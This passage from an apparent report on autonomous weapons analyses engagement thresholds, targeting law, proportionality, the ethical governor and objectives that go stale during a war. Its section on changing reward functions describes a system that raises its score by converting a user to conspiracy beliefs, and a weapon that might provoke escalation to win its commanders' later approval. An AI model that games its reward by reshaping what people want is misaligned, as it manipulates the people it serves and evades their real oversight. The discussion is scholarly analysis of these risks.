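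The third planner predicted how the enemy would respond to each placement, adjusted the placement, and repeated this up to ten times. It did up to 158 percent better than a planner that ignored the enemy's response when the enemy was adaptive and the starting beliefs about the threat were deceptive. It did no better when the starting beliefs were the same for all bases or based only on each base's value, and it did not always settle on a plan when the threat was more concentrated. One likely reason is that it looked for a single best placement. In the example of the two crossings, a planner that kept adjusting a fixed plan would switch between them forever.

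### Possibilities missing from the list

All these rules need a list of what might be true. Manski calls the items on this list "known unknowns" and accepts that decision theory does not deal with possibilities that nobody has thought of. Choi and Li's planner has the same limit, because they assume that intelligence officers have identified every type of threat before the flight. If the real threat is of a type the officers did not identify, the planner may become confident that it is one of the types they did.

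Omitting a possibility can change the decision even under a cautious rule. Suppose the vehicle in the first table could also be bait that leads a pursuing drone into an ambush, with scores of −20 for attacking, 0 for holding fire and −40 for tracking. Maximin and minimax regret both selected tracking from the original table, but both select holding fire when this third possibility is included. A designer who used either rule without considering bait would build a drone that follows it, and would wrongly describe that drone as robust.

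Info-gap theory partly answers this objection, since it sets no limit on how wrong the estimate may be. Sisso and colleagues also let the probabilities on their map add up to less than one, to allow for a target outside all the patches. But this covers only errors in quantities that the designers chose to include, so allowing for a large error in the probability of a launcher does not account for the possibility of an ambush.

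Designers could add a row for "something else" and score it pessimistically, with −500 for attacking, 0 for holding fire and −8 for tracking. Maximin and minimax regret would then rule out an attack for as long as the row stayed in the table, however strong the evidence, which brings back the paralysis. For the weapon to be of any use, the designers would have to let it delete the row once the evidence reached a strength they had specified, which would be an engagement threshold.

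## Legal and moral limits on what may be traded off

The law of war limits how low an army may set an engagement threshold and how much civilian harm it may accept for a military gain, but it doesn't specify a number for either. Anyone who programs a weapon to operate unsupervised must choose these numbers. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt is acceptable, and philosophers disagree about whether a weapon may trade off civilian harm at all.

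### The law of targeting as a decision rule

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it. According to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019), the country generally accepts the treaty's targeting provisions as customary law, though it long rejected the two provisions on doubt.

| Provision | What it requires | What a weapon's rule would need |
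|---|---|---|
| Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a house, school or similar object is not in military use | A measure of doubt, with holding fire as the starting point |
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Another look whenever one is feasible |
| Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | A comparison of weapons, angles and times |
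| Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" | Estimates of both the harm and the advantage |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | Repeated checks for as long as the attack can be stopped |

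The treaty places these duties on people, so a weapon that cannot perform one of the checks may still be lawful if its commander has made that check unnecessary, for example by using the weapon only against warships far out at sea.

The duty to verify a target is stricter than the expected-utility test for taking a second look. The expected-utility test depends partly on the value someone assigned to the target, while the treaty requires a second look whenever one is feasible. The difference is smaller than it seems, because armies count military considerations when they decide what is feasible.

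Few weapons come close to satisfying article 57(2)(b) by themselves. Harpy aborts its dive if the radar stops emitting, but this checks only for a signal to follow and would not detect a bus that had parked beside the radar.

### How much doubt is too much

The diplomats who drafted the treaty never defined "doubt". They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until their status was "otherwise established". They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal to keep that presumption until there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the law must permit some attacks despite doubt, because states have always carried them out.

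Later standards are hardly more precise. The British military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. In 2009 the ICRC wrote that the standard depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would cause. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations, records agreement among its experts that "some doubt" does not make an attack unlawful, but does not settle how much doubt would.

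Schmitt and Schauss proposed that a more valuable target justifies more uncertainty. They expressed the idea as an inequality:

$$V_{DE} \cdot P_{DE} > V_{UH} \cdot P_{UH}$$

The left side is the value of the effect the attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. To achieve it, the attacker must identify the target correctly, the attack must kill or destroy the target, and its loss must have the intended effect on the enemy. The right side is the harm done if the target turns out to be a civilian or civilian object, multiplied by the probability of that harm. This harm requires a wrong identification and an attack that succeeds.

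If the attack is equally likely to succeed in either case, that factor cancels. Writing $p$ for the probability of a correct identification and $N$ for how far the target's loss would produce the desired effect, the inequality becomes

$$p > \frac{V_{UH}}{V_{UH} + N\,V_{DE}}$$

This is the expected-utility engagement threshold with one extra term, $N$. Suppose the target is an insurgent commander, and the harm and value are still 9 and 1. If his death would certainly disrupt his group, $N$ is 1 and the threshold stays at 0.90. If a capable deputy would probably replace him at once, $N$ might be 0.5, and the threshold rises to about 0.95.

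The formula sets a disturbingly low threshold for very valuable targets. If the value is 81 and $N$ is 1, the threshold is 0.10, so an attacker could kill someone who was nine times as likely to be a civilian as the commander. Schmitt and Schauss accept that an attack may never rest on mere speculation, but they don't say whether a 10 percent chance counts as speculation. They also warn against applying their formulas mechanically. An unsupervised weapon can't follow that warning as an officer could, because it can only apply the numbers stored in it.

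The legal scholar Adil Haque sets a firmer minimum. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to support a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on what would happen if the soldier held fire. A soldier who sees three armed men needs Haque's highest level of certainty that they are insurgents if they threaten nobody at the moment, but only the lowest level if they seem about to attack a much larger group. The required certainty rises steeply as the target becomes less important, because Haque thinks that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings philosophy into the law.

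Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, borrowed his standards from American rules on police searches. He would require "reasonable suspicion" to attack ordinary military targets, "probable cause" for objects normally used by civilians, and a "preponderance" of the evidence for civilians taking part in hostilities. This would be the easiest scheme to program, since each type of target has its own threshold. But lawyers usually take "preponderance" to mean more likely than not, and an engagement threshold of 0.5 implies that killing a civilian by mistake is only as bad as killing a fighter is good.

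### The American position

In 2015 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* said that the law does not presume anyone to be a civilian. It argued that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, called this a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

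Commanders may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage, so the American standard also varies with the value of the target. Speculation is not enough to justify an attack, so a commander may not, for example, treat a man as a target merely because he is of military age.

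Good faith here means an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. With an unsupervised weapon, the commander must hold that belief about targets the weapon has not yet found. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, only 32 percent of those the detector flagged were valid targets. A commander who knew that figure could hardly believe that whatever the weapon attacked would be a military objective.

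The manual's examples of feasible precautions include checking no-strike lists and reviewing approved targets when new information arrives. A drone can carry a no-strike list, but without a communications link it cannot receive updates to the list after launch.

Some military lawyers think the new text demands too much. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, called the presumption a misnomer. A second Lieber Institute article on the revision argues that presuming civilian status is a leftover from counterinsurgency that the Army should drop before it has to fight a larger war. Others think the text still demands too little, because it requires "feasible precautions" where the treaty requires "all feasible precautions". An analysis on Lawfare took a middle position, saying that no scholar now claims the slightest doubt forbids an attack, but that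 some doubts that go beyond speculation should still prevent one.

The 2023 wording still appears to be in force, but the Pentagon has cut the staff who put it into practice. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May on how well the department had carried out its plan to reduce civilian harm. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* summarises the finding as a violation of both Pentagon policy and federal law. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the Pentagon might partly restore the programme. In August 2026, the Pentagon told Congress it had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026).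 An autonomous weapon would depend on such staff even more than a pilot does, because someone has to study where civilians are before it is launched.

### Why proportionality resists a formula

The rule of proportionality applies even when the target is certainly military. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Winter calls this a fundamentally utilitarian idea and suggests that programmers start from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's method of adding up pleasures and pains, but leaves the algorithms to others.

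A weapon would have trouble judging an attack's military advantage because that depends on the wider plan. Schmitt and Schauss point out that troops retreating in disarray are usually worth less as targets than troops who are fighting, and that cutting an enemy's communications achieves less if there is a backup system. A camera cannot detect a backup system. Several states, including Britain, also count the advantage of an attack as a whole instead of judging each part separately. If ten drones attack a convoy, what the tenth adds depends on what the other nine have hit, and the tenth may not have that information.

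The two sides of the comparison also have no common unit. Some of the treaty's drafters objected that the rule compared "incommensurate values", and feared that armies could always justify civilian deaths by claiming a large enough advantage. Lives can sometimes serve as the unit. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, a planner can compare the people it would kill with the bystanders an attack on it would kill. Such a comparison is much harder for a radar whose destruction might help an offensive next week.

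Even a careful commander may be unable to say whether two civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a particular radar. If the deaths and the military gain were exactly balanced, adding a supply truck to the gain would be enough to decide the question. Usually the commander still can't decide, which suggests that they have no precise exchange rate between the two. Their preferences then fail the completeness condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and no single utility function represents them. A designer who specifies one anyway is adding a judgement that the commander never made.

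Some cases remain easy. An attack that achieves more and harms fewer people is better however military gain is weighed against harm, and destroying a block of flats to kill one sentry is clearly disproportionate even without a formula. The harder cases fall between these two, in what the ICRC's commentary on the treaty describes as a "fairly broad margin of judgment".

### Casualty estimates and cut-offs

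Before many air strikes, armed forces nevertheless estimate how many civilians the strike would kill and compare the estimate with a cut-off. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003 the New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all. In October 2023 Israel allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike in Gaza, according to the same newspaper.

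A programmer could in principle copy the cut-offs that officers use for expected civilian deaths, but these mostly determine who makes the decision. In Iraq, a strike expected to kill 31 civilians went to a more senior official, while an officer considering one expected to kill 29 still had to judge whether that many deaths would be excessive for the target. An unsupervised weapon cannot refer a hard case to a superior, so its designers would have to turn the cut-off into either a prohibition or a permission.

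A cut-off also applies only to the harm, so officers must still judge the military advantage. Someone who studied many approved and rejected strikes could estimate how much harm officers accepted for a given advantage. The Israeli and American figures suggest that this amount would differ between armies and wars.

Cut-offs are more useful in a weapon when they are very strict. For counterterrorism strikes outside active battlefields, the United States in 2013 required "near certainty" both that the target was correct and that no noncombatant would be hurt. If a weapon attacks only when it detects nobody else within the range of its warhead, the expected harm is close to zero. Almost any real military advantage then makes the attack proportionate, so the weapon needs no formula for proportionality. But it needs a sensor that can find people behind walls, and it will pass up many lawful targets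 in towns.

### Harm as a cost and harm as a constraint

Suppose a drone has found what is certainly a launcher, but attacking it may kill a bystander. If the death counts as a loss of 90 and destroying the launcher as a gain of 10, the drone attacks if the chance of killing the bystander is below about 11 percent. If destroying the launcher counts as a gain of 100, the drone attacks even when the death is certain.

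Many people think it is wrong in principle to trade civilian lives against other goals, and would make not killing civilians an absolute constraint. Such a constraint is easy to apply when the facts are known, but its meaning is unclear under uncertainty. Forbidding every action that might kill a civilian would rule out practically every attack, because the probability is never exactly zero, while forbidding only actions that are certain to kill one would rule out almost nothing.

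One way to apply an absolute ban on killing civilians under uncertainty is to set a probability cut-off, such as forbidding any attack with more than a 5 percent chance of killing a civilian. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith objected in a 2006 paper on absolutist moral theories that two actions can each fall under the cut-off but together exceed it. Two independent attacks with a 4 percent risk each have a combined risk of 7.8 percent. For ten such attacks, the chance of killing at least one civilian is 34 percent, and for a hundred it is 98 percent.

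Applying the cut-off to the whole flight avoids this, but oddly makes whether a drone attacks a given truck depend on what it happened to encounter earlier. If a drone is limited to 5 percent overall and has already made one attack with a 4 percent risk, it may carry out a second only if the risk of that attack is below about 1 percent.

Choosing the cut-off also involves a trade-off between military gain and civilian deaths. Out of 1,000 attacks whose risk of killing civilians is exactly at the cut-off, about 50 would kill civilians if the cut-off is 5 percent, and about 10 if it is 1 percent. Anyone who prefers 5 percent has decided that the additional military gain is worth the additional deaths. But unlike a penalty for civilian deaths that is weighed against military gain, a cut-off stays the same however valuable the target is, so nobody can get around it by exaggerating the target's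 importance.

### Lazar on killing under uncertainty

The philosopher Seth Lazar has written several papers on how to decide what to do when the facts are uncertain, including "In Dubious Battle" (2018). He writes as a deontologist, holding that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they lead to better results. Critics had complained that deontologists could explain what to do only when the facts were known. Lazar replied that deontologists can use more of ordinary decision theory than people assumed, by weighing moral reasons by how likely they are to apply.

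On this view, killing a civilian does not have to count the same as letting one die. If a drone kills one person by mistake, or fails to attack a launcher that then kills one person, one person dies either way, but the mistaken killing may be a much more serious wrong. A designer could represent this with a higher value of $H$. The rule would still weigh harms against gains, but very differently from a rule that only counted deaths.

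Lazar argued in "Risky Killing" that killing an innocent person is worse the greater the risk that the killer knowingly took. A killer who thought there was a 40 percent chance that the target was innocent shows less respect for the victim than one who thought the chance was 1 percent. For a weapon, the relevant beliefs are presumably those of the people who set its threshold and launched it.

This would make the harm in the threshold formula increase with the doubt. In the last column of the table, the assumed harm of a false engagement rises steadily from 9, when the risk of error is close to zero, to 99, when the attacker knows that the target is a civilian. These numbers are only illustrative.

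| Value of a valid hit | Threshold if harm is always 9 | The same, with a floor of 0.80 | Threshold if harm rises with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 81 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Lazar's argument makes it much harder to justify a doubtful attack by the target's value, but with these numbers it does not rule out attacking someone who is probably a civilian. A floor like Haque's rules out such attacks. A designer could use both, treating the floor as a constraint and applying the rising threshold above it.

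Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach also defended absolutism, in "Axiological Absolutism and Risk". Their main example was the claim that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a life, and they argued that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate such views. One way is to put a ceiling on the lesser value. Suppose military gains can add at most 4.5 to the value of an act, while killing a civilian subtracts 90. No gain could then justify an act certain to kill a civilian, but the largest gain could justify a risk of up to 5 percent, so choosing the ceiling is the same kind of decision as choosing a cut-off.

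### The ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build such limits into a weapon is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues described in 2009. It is separate software between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. Arkin named it after the governor on a steam engine, which stops the engine from running too fast.

When the robot proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area". It then checks these statements against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and obligations to use force taken from the mission's rules of engagement. The attack can proceed only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it, so a robot with no relevant instruction holds fire.

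A proposal that meets the first stage's constraints goes to a second stage, which trades off harm against military gain. This stage searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with little harm to anything else. The amount of harm allowed depends on the target's military importance. If the search finds no acceptable combination, the system does not permit firing.

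Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. One scenario followed a real case from 2006, when American forces had drone pictures of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan but held fire because the fighters were in a cemetery. The governor also withheld fire, because the target's location matched a cemetery it was prohibited from attacking. The simulation supplied the facts, so the test checked the governor's logic but could not show whether a real aircraft would have recognised the fighters or uninvolved mourners. A cemetery is also an unusually easy case because its location is fixed.

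Critics have focused on the factual inputs the governor depends on. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby 2021) cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who argued that sensors might enable a robot to recognize something as human but not much else. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but detecting a person in an image does not establish whether that person is a fighter or has just surrendered. The governor cannot correct a mistake about this, because a statement such as "the target is a combatant" passes its checks whether or not it is true.

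Bellaby adds that even the large body of law derived from just war theory may not be detailed enough to program. This seems right for proportionality but less so for rules about cemeteries. He also argues that people remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, even though machine learning makes it harder for them to predict or control.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) raises a more theoretical objection. In its main example, an engineer who may be a saboteur delivers software for a railway switch. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe, and detain her if any input could make it send a train towards workers on the track. There is always a right answer, but no algorithm can find it in every case, even though the robot may read all the code.

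The proof rests on Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program could always determine whether any other program would eventually stop. Somebody could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either prediction would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist. Englert and colleagues extended this result to whether a program will ever carry out a particular instruction, such as the one that moves the switch.

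The result is correct, but it is a weak objection to the ethical governor, which checks one proposed attack against a fixed list and does not have to analyse arbitrary programs. Engineers can also use only software simple enough to check. The argument matters more for an army that buys a large piece of weapon software from a supplier it doesn't trust, because no general method is guaranteed to find every hidden instruction.

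### Weights derived from simulation

The ethical governor relies on people to say how important each target is. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposed calculating some of the weights automatically, because a computer can simulate far more battles than officers could judge one by one. People would define the ethical measures beforehand, the computer would weigh them during the simulations, and a commander would choose from the few options it returned. The paper assumes that somebody has already found acceptable measures.

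In the example, an autonomous weapon faces an approaching column of armoured vehicles. The example compares two scenarios to determine which suits the weapon better. Each is scored on force protection, which represents the military advantage of attacking, and proportionality, which is higher when an attack is more acceptable. The scores came from 1,200 random draws used in place of a simulation, with 300 for each combination of scenario and attribute. Force protection averaged 15 and proportionality 4 in the first scenario, compared with 8 and 10 in the second.

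With these averages, the first scenario ranks higher if force protection has more than about 46 percent of the total weight. Akay and colleagues calculated the weights in three ways, all based on how much each score varied.

| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
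| Comparison with an expert's forecast | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison between attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

They took the reversal in the second row as evidence that human judgement matters. But the reversal may instead occur because none of the formulas measures how important an attribute is.

The first method gives more weight to an attribute whose variance is spread evenly between the scenarios, but the paper's stated aim is to give it less, because such an attribute does little to distinguish the scenarios. Subtracting each attribute's information content from the maximum possible value would match that aim. The weight of force protection would then be about 0.38, and the second scenario would rank first.

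The second method compares an expert's forecast of how an attribute's variance will be split between the scenarios with the split the simulation produces. The more the two differ, the more weight the attribute gets. For proportionality, the expert forecast a split of 10 and 90 percent, and the simulation produced 20 and 80. If the expert had forecast 20 and 80, proportionality would have received no weight. The third method gives equal weights whenever there are only two attributes, whatever the data.

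The lack of a common unit is a problem here too, because the ranking depends on the scale chosen for each criterion. Halving every force-protection score, as if someone had chosen a different scale, leaves all the weights unchanged but makes the second scenario rank first under all three methods. Akay and colleagues acknowledge that their weights differ from a person's view of what is important. They rely on the decision maker to build that view into the scales, so someone must decide how much military advantage offsets a given amount of civilian harm before the method is applied.

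They also suggest that an autonomous system could use the method to decide whether to fire, which is riskier than using it to compare test scenarios. They write that casualties should have less weight if they are high in every scenario, and so vary little. That makes sense for choosing between attacks that would all kill about the same number of people, because the number of deaths does not help to distinguish them. But a weapon can also hold fire, and a low weight on casualties would make it less likely to do so when every possible attack would kill many civilians.

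## Why objectives change during a war

Commanders may set a weapon's values, thresholds and limits carefully before launch, but their objectives can change before the weapon finds a target. A weapon that keeps pursuing an objective its commanders no longer want has a stale objective. Better sensors and more accurate probabilities do not solve this problem, because the weapon may correctly identify a target that its commanders no longer want to attack.

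### Four kinds of change

Suppose a drone searches an area for a day. Four kinds of change could make its commanders want it to act differently, and each calls for a different response.

| Change | What it alters in the decision rule | What the weapon needs |
|---|---|---|
| New facts under the same objective | The probabilities | A fresh look at the target |
| A new ranking of targets | The value of hitting each target | New values or a new priority list |
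| A new limit | Which attacks are permitted | An added constraint |
| The end of the mission or the war | Whether to attack at all | A reset, which cancels the objective |

Armed forces already handle these changes in separate steps. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on NATO doctrine and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe how the alliance chooses targets. The member states' representatives set the political aims and approve broad sets of targets, and a commander turns these into tasks. Staff then check the intelligence on each target, ask whether attacking it still serves the commander's aims, and rank the approved targets. They also keep lists of restricted targets and of places that nobody may strike. They repeat these steps throughout a campaign because the targets and their surroundings keep changing.

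An unsupervised weapon uses the results of this work as they stood at launch. Ekelhof quotes a US Air Force warning that people absorbed in daily details can lose sight of their commander's aims, so that attacks become "blind target servicing". A weapon that has only a list of targets always attacks this way, because it has no information about those aims.

### A surrendering crew, a bridge and a ceasefire

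If the drone finds a rocket launcher whose crew have climbed out and raised their hands, the facts have changed but the objective has not. Long before the drone was launched, Additional Protocol I protected people who clearly surrender, and the commanders presumably never wanted to kill them. Headquarters therefore does not need to send a new order, and may not know about the surrender. The drone needs a way to recognise surrender and a constraint against attacking people who surrender, and if it has neither, it was faulty from the start.

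In the morning, commanders want a bridge destroyed to keep enemy reinforcements out of a town. By the afternoon, their own troops have taken the town and need the bridge to advance. The drone's camera shows the same bridge as before, and the drone still identifies it correctly, but the commanders' objective has changed. They may have given the bridge a new value, so that they would accept its loss only to stop a major counterattack, or they may have set a new limit that forbids anyone to attack it without their approval.

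Whether this change counts as a new objective or a new fact also depends on how the objective was worded. If a drone was told to "destroy this bridge", it needs a new objective once the town is captured. If it was told to "keep reinforcements out of the town", the capture is a new fact, from which the drone could in principle work out that the bridge no longer matters. A broader objective therefore becomes outdated less easily, but the drone must then judge who holds a town instead of only recognising a bridge.

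A ceasefire usually ends the mission, but one that covers only power stations adds a new limit, and a three-day truce suspends the objective without cancelling it. The drone has almost no chance of detecting any of these changes by itself, because an enemy tank looks the same after a ceasefire begins. A pause in the shooting is weak evidence of a ceasefire, since armies also stop shooting to move or reload. Missing a ceasefire is much worse than using an outdated target ranking, which may only lead the drone to hit a less useful target. After a ceasefire, every attack is unwanted, and a single one could restart the fighting.

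### Payne's argument

The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne argued in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015) that we should expect objectives to change during a war because of how people form their aims. He developed the argument in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

Payne starts from the premise that people often learn what they want, and how badly they want it, only once "the shooting is under way". For example, an attack that wounds a country's pride may make its leaders fight hard for something they had hardly cared about. His historical examples are the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba, in which leaders proceeded tentatively amid confusion and fear. These are good evidence that political aims can take shape during a crisis, but weaker evidence about how often commanders change their minds about particular targets. Ekelhof's account of constant revision is better evidence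 on that point.

The next premise is that a machine follows the goals and rules of engagement that people gave it earlier. Payne thought that these could not cover every contingency. Soldiers whose rules conflict often act without resolving the conflict and work out afterwards which rule should have applied, but a designer has to choose the rule beforehand. The machine also lacks the pride and fear that helped change people's minds, so its goals do not change when theirs do.

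The argument also depends on people being unable to tell the machine their new goals in time. Payne wrote that communication slows a machine down, distorts the message and gives the enemy something to exploit. Keeping a human in the loop would help, and he accepted the delay where the worst result is a lost robot. But he thought pausing for guidance was a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines respond at once.

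An autonomous weapon's conduct can drift away from what people want. When it operates unsupervised, nobody can give it new goals, so the size of the gap depends mainly on how much people's goals change. Commanders who decide they want more force can send another weapon, but if they decide they want less, they cannot undo what the first one has destroyed.

Payne did not think states should respond with a ban. He doubted adversaries would cooperate, and he expected technology to change too fast for states to agree on enforceable definitions. The UN group's working definition, adopted in September 2026, weakens his second reason somewhat, although it is not binding.

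### What people wanted, want now or may want later

Even a machine that could keep up with people's changing wishes would need a way to choose which wishes to serve. Payne listed three candidates: what people wanted at the outset, what they want now, and what the machine estimates would best suit the future they might want.

Suppose destroying the bridge was worth 10 at launch and is worth −30 now that the army plans to cross it. If the advance fails and the enemy counterattacks over the bridge, commanders will wish it were gone, and destroying it will have been worth 20. A weapon that serves their original wishes attacks, while one that serves their present wishes holds fire. A weapon that serves their future wishes has to forecast the battle, and attacks if it estimates that the advance is more than 60 percent likely to fail. It may therefore destroy the bridge while its own army still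 plans to cross.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave a mathematical version of these candidates. They had chatbots and recommendation systems in mind. In their model, a person's values at a given moment are a reward function $R_\theta$, and $\theta$ can change over time. The system chooses its actions to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

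where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The designer must decide which $\theta$ to use. It can be the person's values at the start ($\theta_0$), at each step ($\theta_t$) or at the end ($\theta_T$).

A system that uses people's starting values can hold them to views they have since abandoned. If it uses their current or final values instead, it may gain by changing what they want. In one example, a man dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, so each later one scores 100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up his reactions at each step scores highest by converting him.

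A weapon could have a similar incentive if it were scored on its commanders' later approval. Provoking the enemy into retaliating may make commanders want more attacks than they did before, which would raise the weapon's score. Few designers would give a drone this goal, but someone might train military planning software on officers' satisfaction with past campaigns, and officers may judge an escalation more kindly after the enemy has responded to it.

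Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose values count and found flaws in all of them. Some encouraged unwanted influence, and others were so cautious that the system often did nothing. One cautious rule allows a course of action only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of values the person might come to have. It forbids the attack on the bridge because the original and present wishes disagree. Such caution would often make a chatbot useless. It may be acceptable for a drone looking for trucks, since holding fire usually does little harm, but a gun defending a ship could not use the rule.

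People's latest wishes do not always deserve priority either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across sessions over up to two weeks. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied more randomly, perhaps from tiredness or inattention.

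A weapon should follow a considered change of mind and ignore a random one, but a changed answer alone does not show which it is. Officers under fire might be less consistent than people filling in a survey, or training might make them more consistent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences exist in layers, so preferences recorded at one moment can misrepresent longer-term commitments. A commander who demands revenge an hour after losing friends may still hold, on reflection, to the limits set before the battle, in which case the older instruction is closer to what the commander wants.

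### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) used a distinction from economics between prediction and judgement, which helps to explain which parts of a decision can become outdated. Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. Judgement means deciding what outcomes are worth. In the formula for the engagement threshold, $p$ is a prediction, while $B$ and $H$ are judgements. Machine learning has made prediction much easier, and they argued that this makes judgement more valuable, just as a fall in the price of bread increases the demand for butter.

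Whether a task suits automation then depends on how good the data are and how clearly people can state their goals.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

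Harpy, used against known types of radar in an active battle, is close to the top left of the table because the radar signals are distinctive and its goal is clear. A camera drone sent to find trucks in an unfamiliar town belongs at the top right. But a weapon's place in the table can change during its flight. If talks begin, the drone's data may be as good as before, but its commanders may no longer agree on whether to attack trucks. The drone would keep pursuing its original goal as if it still belonged in the top row.

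Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that when objectives changed, junior soldiers would have to judge on the spot whether a prediction still served the mission, and even reprogram systems when unforeseen problems arose. An unsupervised weapon has no soldier at hand to do this. In a later journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they concluded that greater reliance on AI would make people more important in war.

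Brenner (2026) similarly wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasting but "cannot be relied on for judgment". Claims about what AI cannot do have often proved wrong, and this one may too. But even a machine with excellent judgement could pursue outdated objectives if its commanders changed them after losing contact with it.

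The enemy can also influence when goals become unclear. Goldfarb and Lindsay argued that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. The adversary may adopt unfamiliar tactics or pursue unexpected aims, which makes predictions worse. It may also present more morally controversial targets or try to change people's views of what force is legitimate, which affects judgement. For example, if an army's drones will attack any command post and the enemy moves its command posts into apartment blocks, the army may suddenly want a limit it had not thought necessary. Objectives are therefore more likely to change at bad moments than if the changes happened at random.

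### Letting the weapon revise its own targets

*The Strategic Robot Problem* (Roff, 2014) gives a reason not to let a weapon update its own target list, which a designer might do to keep its objectives current. Roff pointed out that most of the debate concerned whether robots could spare civilians and neglected how armed forces decide what to attack. Drawing up a target list is a matter of strategy, because it means deciding which losses would bring the enemy closer to defeat. Roff concluded that giving this task to a machine would undermine the chain of command and make the humans in it redundant.

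Ekelhof's account supports the claim that target lists are strategic. In NATO, each target should be traceable to a military goal, and each goal to a political one. A planner considering an attack on an oil refinery has to think about how the enemy uses it, what a fire would do to the population, and who will pay to rebuild it after the war. But Ekelhof was less pessimistic about machines in this process. She thought they could reduce human control if armed forces introduced them carelessly, or increase it by giving people a better understanding of the situation.

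Roff's conclusion seems too strong for a machine that proposes targets to a staff, since the commander can still reject them. It also does not apply to Harpy, because people compile its library. It applies well to a weapon like the combat aircraft that Husain and Porter proposed, which could add targets to its own list and would be making strategy without human oversight if it lost its communications link.

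Payne's and Roff's arguments together imply that a weapon with a fixed objective may keep pursuing it after nobody wants it any more, but that letting the weapon revise its objective may lead it to choose one nobody ever wanted. Designers can reduce both risks by letting the weapon remove targets from its list by itself but never add any. It could then remove the bridge from its list after detecting friendly vehicles on it, and the worst result of a mistake would be failing to attack a valid target.

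### Soldiers with old orders

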